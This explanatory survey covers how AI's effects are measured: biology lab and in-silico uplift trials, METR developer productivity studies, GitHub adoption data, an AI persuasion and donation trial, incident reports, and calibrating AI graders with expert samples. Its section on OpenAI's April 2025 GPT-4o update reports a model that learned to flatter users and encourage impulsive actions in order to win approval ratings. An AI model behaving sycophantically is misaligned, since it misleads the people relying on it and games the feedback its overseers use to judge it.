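Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks in one statistical model. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related.

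*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means tripling the success rate. The trial did not show uplift, but it also did not rule out a doubling, which both intervals include and which might alarm a biosecurity official.

The finer measures favour AI more clearly. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A score that counts only finished work can hide partial progress, as exact matching does with arithmetic. Counting steps is still a proxy, because someone who completes more of them may never finish the task. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would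 have helped.

### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
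| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast that 27% of the AI group would succeed was clearly too high, since it would have meant about 21 successes instead of four. The forecasters therefore underestimated how hard the work was. They may still have been right about how much AI multiplies success, because the ratio of their forecasts with and without AI (27% to 12%, or 2.25) lies within the trial's confidence interval.

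Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. When they imagined a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median was 0.7%. Novices' success in a laboratory is thus another proxy for the risk of an outbreak, though a more direct one than an exam score. The trial supplied the materials and equipment, which an attacker would have to obtain, but it also limited participants to eight weeks and a fixed set of tools.

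### The same question on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts, who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

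The models were from about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so their age can't explain the difference in results. A more likely reason is that a model can answer a written question by itself. A novice can copy the answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they also have to carry out the instructions and notice when something goes wrong. Also, one ratio compares accuracy on questions, while the other compares completed work.

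The study's long list of tasks makes it look larger and more strictly randomised than it was. It had only 57 participants. Ten alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 did programming tasks under only one of those conditions. Participants knew whether they had AI, so their expectations may also have affected their effort.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often beat the novices who were using them, as in the medical trial. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate what a person acting on its advice will achieve. But it may also show what people could achieve once they learn to use the model better, so a regulator has reason to look at both the model's score alone and the score of people using it.

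### Programmers who thought they were faster

In software, the proxy is often the user's own opinion. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested the accuracy of that opinion in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Most who used it chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

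Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although almost everyone had expected them to take less time. The estimate adjusts for the tasks that allowed AI being, by chance, somewhat harder.

| | Estimated effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
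| Trial result | +19% |

On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80.

The trial also relied on the developers' own reports of how long they worked on each task. But recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions, and the researchers could compare some of the reported times with screen recordings. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, even though they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without.

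The recordings suggest one reason. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. Some said AI made the work less tiring, and easier work may feel faster. Measuring productivity by lines of code would also have been misleading, because developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI.

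The slowdown applies to people who knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues noted that AI could still save a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to help in the setting they studied.

### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In METR (2026), the original developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers' tasks took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

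The main problem was selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 23%, but if he submits only the first six to a randomised trial, the trial will show 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for the ones he held back.

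*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) calculates how much of a speed-up selection could hide. The overall speed-up in the data is about 6%, but it rises to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour large effects among the missing tasks and developers. The 20% figure is not an estimate of the actual speed-up.

Other problems made the times harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while doing something else, so it was unclear how much time to count for the task.

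METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, though the tasks would be less like their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none, but that would probably put off even more of the people who rely on it.

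Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, and METR (2026) describes them as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. In its own survey, METR asks separately how much faster AI makes people and how much more value they produce with it. The two can differ, because a programmer may use AI to finish many small jobs that hardly matter. But to answer either question, people still have to imagine their work without AI, and the developers in the first trial got this wrong.

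### Students' practice and their exams

Teachers can separate AI's help from its lasting effect more simply, by taking the AI away and setting an exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which students studied with unrestricted AI, guided AI or no AI. On a 15-question exam without AI, both AI groups scored close to the control group, with unrestricted users 0.04 standard deviations higher and guided users 0.12 lower. The students with AI had attempted fewer practice questions, so a teacher who judged learning by the amount of practice would have expected them to do worse.

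*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a larger trial in which instructors had to specify how they would measure learning, engagement and satisfaction before they knew whether their course would get AI. This stopped them from later choosing whichever measure made AI look best.

### Attitudes and real donations

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. But campaigns and charities want people to act, and agreeing with a statement requires no action. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

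In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI and 19 professional canvassers tried to change people's views on UK policies through text chat. AI moved people's agreement 5.9 points more than the canvassers did on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

In another trial, 2,888 people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity.

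| | Extra donation compared with the neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

Here the proxy gave the right ranking, since AI beat the canvassers on donations as well as on attitudes. The two experiments used different topics and instructions to the AI, so they can't show how closely attitude change predicts donations. AI's advantage may also depend on the setting. In a separate experiment on attitudes, the researchers limited AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, and it did no better than coached debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition (difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

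Participants' impressions were a poor guide to the accuracy of what they heard. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants gave this time. The first donations were real, but they were small, came from money people had just received, and did not show that people would keep giving. A charity that wants regular donors would need to follow participants for longer.

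### Small samples and old models

A developer can rerun a benchmark on the day a new model comes out, but a trial with people takes months, and its results apply most directly to the models it used.

| Trial | Data collected | Published | Models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | August–October 2024 | February 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
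| Hong and colleagues | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | October 2025–May 2026 | June 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |

The finding that AI slowed experienced developers could quickly go out of date as newer models are released. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may last longer because it depends more on people, although they might judge better after years of using AI.

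A trial can also have many observations but few participants. The 246 programming tasks came from 16 developers, and about 1,000 fundraising conversations came from 18 canvassers. More tasks from the same 16 developers would give a better estimate of AI's effect on them, but would do little to show its effect on other programmers.

Participants may differ from the people a decision concerns in ways that are hard to correct for. Most of the novices in the laboratory study were Boston-area students, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since a determined attacker might be more skilled with AI or have better tools. The people who gave to Save the Children had signed up for paid online studies, and someone who would never agree to a long chat with a stranger might respond differently.

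## Records of AI systems in use

METR's second trial had problems because many developers would not work without AI. Researchers can study records of ordinary work without asking anyone to give up AI, and these records can cover far more people than a trial. But the people in them chose whether to use AI, so researchers need another way to estimate what they would have done without it.

### From lines of code to releases

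In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared three kinds of AI tool. *Autocomplete* suggests code as a programmer types. *Sync agents*, such as Claude Code, write and edit code while the programmer follows along. *Async agents*, such as OpenAI's Codex, take a task and work on it alone.

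The researchers first had to find out when each developer started using a tool. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them confidential records for GitHub Copilot. For other tools, they looked for traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they used the date a developer first edited such a file as the starting date.

They then matched each new user with a developer who had been about as active exactly one year earlier. They avoided controls from the same year because many of those developers might have been using AI privately. Programmers also tend to pick up new tools when they are busy, so each control had to have submitted a pull request on the matching date. For each pair, the researchers calculated

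effect = (user's weekly output ÷ user's earlier average) − (control's weekly output ÷ control's earlier average).

Suppose both developers used to make four commits (saved sets of related changes) a week. If the AI user now makes ten and the control makes five, their rates are 2.5 and 1.25 times what they were. The effect is the difference, 1.25, or 125% of the original rate.

These were the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool.

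| Outcome | Autocomplete | Sync agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Async agents added another 34% to commits, bringing the total for all three tools to about 180%. The corresponding total for releases is 30%, but it excludes async agents because they cannot publish releases themselves. Without async agents, the total for commits is about 140%.

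To test whether busy periods could look like the effect of a tool, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of 23%. Even if all of Docker's 23% came from busy periods, most of the 109% effect for sync agents would remain.

The percentages average the gains of individual developers and don't measure growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make 11% more commits. Sync agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so total output probably grew by less than these averages.

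The figures for releases are also less certain than those for commits. The method divides by a developer's earlier average, so it has to drop anyone who had released nothing in the preceding weeks. That left 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users and excluded people whom AI might have helped to publish their first program. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of GitHub's sync agent or Codex, perhaps because different kinds of developers chose each tool.

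### Human work between the stages

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work that each stage still needs. Someone has to decide which code belongs together, review it and prepare it for release. In their model, if one stage produces A times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage produces

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

times as much as before, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on what it receives from the previous one, and σ is how easily extra material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3.

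Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that change, the formula gives a 54% increase in files, compared with the measured 51%. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives increases of 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%, compared with the measured 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%.

The researchers chose θ and σ to fit these same results, so the close match is weak evidence that human work is the cause. Lines of code may also have risen so much partly because agents write wordier code, though that can't explain the difference between commits and releases. Delay might explain some of that difference, because the effect on releases built up gradually and some of the extra code may reach users after the study's 30 weeks.

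### More apps, but no more use

Releases are still a proxy for software that people use, so Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play recovered a little after years of decline. Releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

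For every store except SourceForge, the researchers also added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed flat or fell. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The researchers take this as evidence that the extra apps are not reaching people who prefer them to existing ones, but that conclusion is too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. An app can also be very useful to the few people it was written for.

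The store figures have no control group either. They compare one period with another, and Chrome downloads were already falling before agents became common. Demirer and colleagues accept that the new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or as good but competing for the same limited attention. Download counts are consistent with both explanations.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

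Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if output rises by 60% among new users and by 10% among these coworkers, AI is estimated to multiply output by 1.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.45. Their main estimate for April 2026 was 1.46, well below the raw 2.09.

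The size of the effect depends on the method. Averaged over the months after adoption, it was 42% in the simplest analysis and 22% after adjusting for each calendar month. Two stricter methods, which use only colleagues who have not yet adopted AI as controls, gave 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use. All the methods assume that new users' output would otherwise have changed as their colleagues' did. If a developer started using AI and decided to work harder in the same month, the records could not separate the two effects.

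The two studies also disagree on why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the effect among early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with how much AI code a developer had already produced. When they added an invented model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. In their data, a rise after a release is therefore poor evidence that the new model caused it. A firm deciding whether to train its staff or wait for better models would need to know which explanation is right.

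After the company made the number of pull requests a target, developers could have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the gains followed each developer's adoption of AI more closely than the announcement of the target. He and colleagues consider this evidence against gaming, but they point out that it doesn't establish the value of the extra code.

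### When merging means less

If AI had produced a lot of bad code, reviewers might have rejected more of it, or developers might have reversed more changes later. He et al. call the merge rate "essentially flat", but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. METR's maintainers had read the code they judged. A merge is weaker evidence of quality when nobody has examined the code closely, so a stable merge rate doesn't show that quality has stayed the same.

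*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, also reports declining human attention to code. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

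The share of reversals can also fall while the number rises. In the company's data, reversals per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, and total pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8. A developer who used to make 20 pull requests a month, one of them a reversal, would now make 36, including 1.4 reversals on average. The share falls from 5% to 3.9%, but there are 40% more mistakes to undo. Neither figure includes faults that nobody has noticed or that developers fix in some other way.

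Neither study measures how many defects reach users, how often the software fails, how hard the code will be to change in a few years, or how much it helps the people who use it. Demirer and colleagues come closest by measuring downloads and ratings, but their GitHub data cover only public code. According to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), about 81.5% of contributions that year were to private projects. The study by He and colleagues includes private code, but from only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

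### An AI update that users liked

AI companies watch how their models behave after release, and sometimes find problems that their tests missed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

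OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. The company's tests of behaviour and ability generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, which compares two versions by giving them to different people, with a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the answers they preferred, and how they used ChatGPT suggested that they liked the new model.

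Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automatic tests and the A/B test over the testers.

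A properly run A/B test has a control group, so this failure had a different cause from the uncertainty in the GitHub data. People may well have liked the new answers, as the test showed, but their approval was a poor proxy for whether the answers were good for them. Someone who asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic yes, then lose the money a year later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

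OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward when it trained the update. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also used ratings, so if the training taught the model to win approval with flattery, the same flattery would have improved its test results.

A small test can also miss serious but rare harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the update had seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would have harmed 50,000 people, but a test on 5,000 users would probably have included none of them.

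OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and block a release on testers' judgement even if the numbers looked good. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI didn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their next warning.

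### Faults in the service around the model

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

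Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. One bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic's privacy controls made users' reports harder to investigate.

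According to Anthropic's status page, which Willison (2025) quotes, the bugs affected "a small percentage" of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August and had a larger effect from 29 August. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to that model in the worst hour, on 31 August.

A rare fault hardly changes an average. If a bug affects 1% of requests and cuts accuracy on them from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test. If the bug affected 16% of requests, the drop would be 6.4 points, which the test should detect if Anthropic ran it at the right hour on the affected servers. A person whose requests keep going to a faulty server would notice the decline much sooner.

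A similar episode followed in 2026 with Claude Code. After about two months of complaints, Anthropic published a report on 23 April that identified three separate changes. Willison (2026) notes that all three were in the software around the model and that the model was not to blame. According to a blog post by Gaugr, the first change, on 4 March, lowered how much the model reasoned by default.

Another change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic found that the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests of the program's individual parts. Two unrelated internal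 experiments had also made the fault hard to reproduce.

A benchmark that runs each task without a long break would never trigger this bug, however many questions it contains. Unlike the compressed models in the laboratory comparisons, this model had not changed, so testing the model alone would not have revealed a problem.

### Complaints and disclosures as evidence

The complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 pointed to real faults, but complaints are a biased measure. Most users never complain, and those who do may be heavy users or people with unusual tasks. If a product's users double in number, complaints may too, without any change in quality. News coverage can also lead people to blame an ordinary mistake on a hidden change.

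People may notice a decline and still be wrong about its cause. In its 2025 report, which Willison quotes, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand and attributed the problems to bugs alone. Users could see that answers had got worse, but they could not check Anthropic's explanation from their conversations.

Complaints and ratings can be biased in different directions. A flattering answer may please the recipient, so it produces good ratings and few complaints, while broken code annoys people immediately. Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal faults like Anthropic's than faults like OpenAI's. Complaints also depend on somebody reading the output. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Claude Code user who points out that in automated work a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

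Published cases can't show how often a wave of complaints is justified, because companies have little reason to write a long report unless they find a fault. If a company found a fault after three of ten waves of complaints and published reports on only those three, someone who read only the reports would wrongly conclude that users are always right.

Companies also decide which faults to disclose and how to describe them. The reports by OpenAI and Anthropic include embarrassing details, such as warnings that OpenAI overruled and tests that failed, so they are less likely to be only publicity. But outsiders can't inspect most of the underlying records. InfoQ reports that Claude Code users also complained that the program passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Anthropic's April report doesn't address this complaint.

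## How to put direct measures in place of proxies

A company learns of some of its model's mistakes through complaints, but these are not a fair sample of the model's work. The company can instead have experts examine a random sample of outputs, then use their verdicts to correct an inexpensive measure that covers thousands of outputs. Survey statisticians have long worked in a similar way, and the approach suits AI models because they produce far more than anyone can read.

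### A procedure for one decision

The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the decision and the quantity it depends on.
2. List what one has to assume to get from each available measure to that quantity.
3. Measure a small random sample as directly as possible.
4. Use that sample to calibrate the cheap measure.
5. Take a new sample when the model or its users change.
6. Compare measures whose errors have different causes.

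Suppose a firm translates product manuals and uses a language model to write the drafts. It has to decide whether its translators should edit the drafts or start from scratch, and editing saves money only if at least half of the drafts need no changes. The firm then needs to know whether at least half would serve customers as they stand, not how good the model is at languages in general.

| Measure | What the firm has to assume |
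|---|---|
| Score on a public translation benchmark | The benchmark's texts resemble manuals, and the model hasn't trained on them |
| Verdict of an AI grader on the firm's own drafts | The grader notices the faults that an expert would notice |
| Verdict of an expert translator | A draft that satisfies an expert also works for customers |
| Customers' success in following the manual | These customers resemble the others |

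Measures further down the table are more direct and more expensive. The firm can't watch customers use thousands of manuals, so it might treat the translators' verdicts as its direct measure and test a few manuals with customers to see whether the translators miss anything.

The sample has to be random. A manager who sends the translators only drafts that clients complained about will overestimate how often drafts have faults, and one who picks short drafts to save time will probably underestimate it. The translators should judge the drafts without seeing the grader's verdicts, which might sway them. Writing down the 50% threshold before the results arrive also helps, because the manager may be tempted to move it afterwards.

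### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. To estimate an average, one adds a correction to the proxy's average:

estimate = average of the proxy in the large sample + average of (truth − proxy) in the small sample.

Here "truth" means the direct measure, such as the translators' verdicts. If both samples come from the same population, the proxy's average cancels out in expectation and leaves the average of the truth, so the method needs no assumption about how good the proxy is. The GlaMBIE Team did something similar when they combined stake measurements with elevation models.

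With n outputs in the small sample and N in the large one, the standard error is

√(variance of (truth − proxy)/n + variance of the proxy/N).

Suppose the firm's AI grader passes 60% of 1,000 drafts. The firm then has both the grader and the translators judge 100 other drafts.

| | Translators accept | Translators reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 36 | 38 |
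| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The grader passed 24 drafts that the translators failed and failed 2 that they passed, so the correction is (2 − 24)/100, or −22 percentage points. The combined estimate is therefore 60% − 22 points = 38%. The translators' verdicts alone would give 40%. The combined estimate is slightly lower because the grader passed 62% of the small sample but 60% of the large one, which suggests that the drafts in the small sample were slightly better than usual.

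For each draft, truth minus proxy is −1, 0 or 1. The variance of this difference is 0.26 − 0.22², or 0.2116, and the variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The standard error is therefore √(0.2116/100 + 0.24/1,000), about 4.9 percentage points. The translators' 100 verdicts alone have a standard error of √(0.24/100), also about 4.9 points, so the 1,000 graded drafts add almost no precision.

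The firm can still make its decision, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 48%, entirely below the 50% threshold. The translators should start from scratch. The grader's uncorrected 60% would have led the firm to the opposite decision. If the threshold were 40%, it would fall inside the interval, and the firm would need more verdicts to decide.

Suppose a better grader passes 44% of the large sample and 44 of the 100 drafts in the small one. The translators reject six of those 44 and accept two that the grader failed, so they again accept 40. The estimate is 40%, and the standard error falls to about 3.2 points. Without the grader, the translators would have had to judge about 230 drafts to reach that precision.

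The size of a grader's bias matters little here because the correction removes it. A grader that marked every draft exactly 20 points too high on a 100-point scale would need hardly any expert checks. The first grader adds so little because its mistakes vary unpredictably from draft to draft.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on the method by giving the proxy less weight when it is less useful. In this case the formula becomes

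estimate = translators' average + λ × (grader's average in the large sample − its average in the small sample),

where λ is the weight. A λ of 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the grader. For the first grader the best value is about 0.51, which gives an estimate of 39% and a standard error of about 4.2 points, worth about 139 translators' verdicts. Grading more drafts would help only a little, since even an unlimited number would raise this to about 145.

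For this method to work, the grader must be independent of the small sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If the firm rewrites the grader's instructions until it agrees with the translators on these 100 drafts, the grader will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small. The firm would need a fresh sample to calibrate the new grader. The two samples must also come from the same kind of work, because a correction based on toaster manuals may not apply to heart monitor manuals.

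### Why each model needs its own calibration

A grader's bias depends on the quality of what it grades. In the example, the first grader passes 95% of the drafts that translators accept (its sensitivity) and fails 60% of those they reject (its specificity). A model whose true acceptance rate is t will therefore receive an average pass rate of

t × 0.95 + (1 − t) × 0.40.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the point at which such a bias changes direction:

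(1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity).

This grader's score matches a model's true rate when that rate is 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. The grader overstates the rate of any model below that level and understates the rate of any model above it. A model with a true rate of 95% would score about 92%. The grader would also shrink the gap between that model and one with a true rate of 40% from 55 points to about 30.

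One can also correct the score by solving the first formula for t. With a pass rate of 60%, t is (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 36%. This differs slightly from 38% because it uses the same verdicts in a different way, and the gap is well within the margin of error. If the grader is close to guessing, the correction requires many more expert verdicts, because the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the two rates change the result a lot.

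Comparing two models is riskier than scoring one, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because a correction may fit one model better than the other. Suppose the firm tries a new model, and the grader passes 65% of its drafts. With the old correction, the new model's true rate appears to be 45%, nine points above the old model's 36%. But the new model writes more fluently, and the grader passes 50% of its bad drafts, compared with 40% of the old model's. The new model's true rate is therefore (0.65 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 33%, which is slightly worse than the old model's.

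The firm therefore needs new expert verdicts when it changes the model, the grader or the grader's instructions, and when clients begin to send a different kind of text. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that allows a judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output. This could help if the grader were reliable on short drafts but lenient on long ones, and the new model wrote more long ones. It wouldn't help with a kind of mistake that the translators had never seen.

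Changes can also happen without anyone deciding on them. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report on monitoring AI systems after release. Its findings include the difficulty of detecting gradual decline, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. A firm that has ten random drafts checked every week will collect 100 new verdicts in ten weeks. That is too slow to catch a sudden fault, but it keeps the calibration from getting years out of date.

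### The limit on AI judges

Developers most want help from AI judges when a new model is better than any before it, because few people can then assess its work quickly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is also where a judge saves least. Let b be the share of answers that the tested model gets right, and let a be how often the judge's verdict on an answer agrees with the true one. If

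0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

then no unbiased method can make n true verdicts worth more than 2n, however many answers the judge marks. At best the developer halves the expert work.

The theorem follows from a more general limit. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, using the judge can multiply the effective number of true verdicts by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and his coauthors show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right, so the factor is at most two.

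Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge's verdict is wrong on 12 of them. Even if the judge catches all ten mistakes, it also rejects 12 sound answers, so more than half of its rejections are wrong. The general limit is then 1.65, so 100 expert verdicts are worth at most 165. If the judge instead misses six mistakes and rejects six sound answers, the limit drops to about 1.13.

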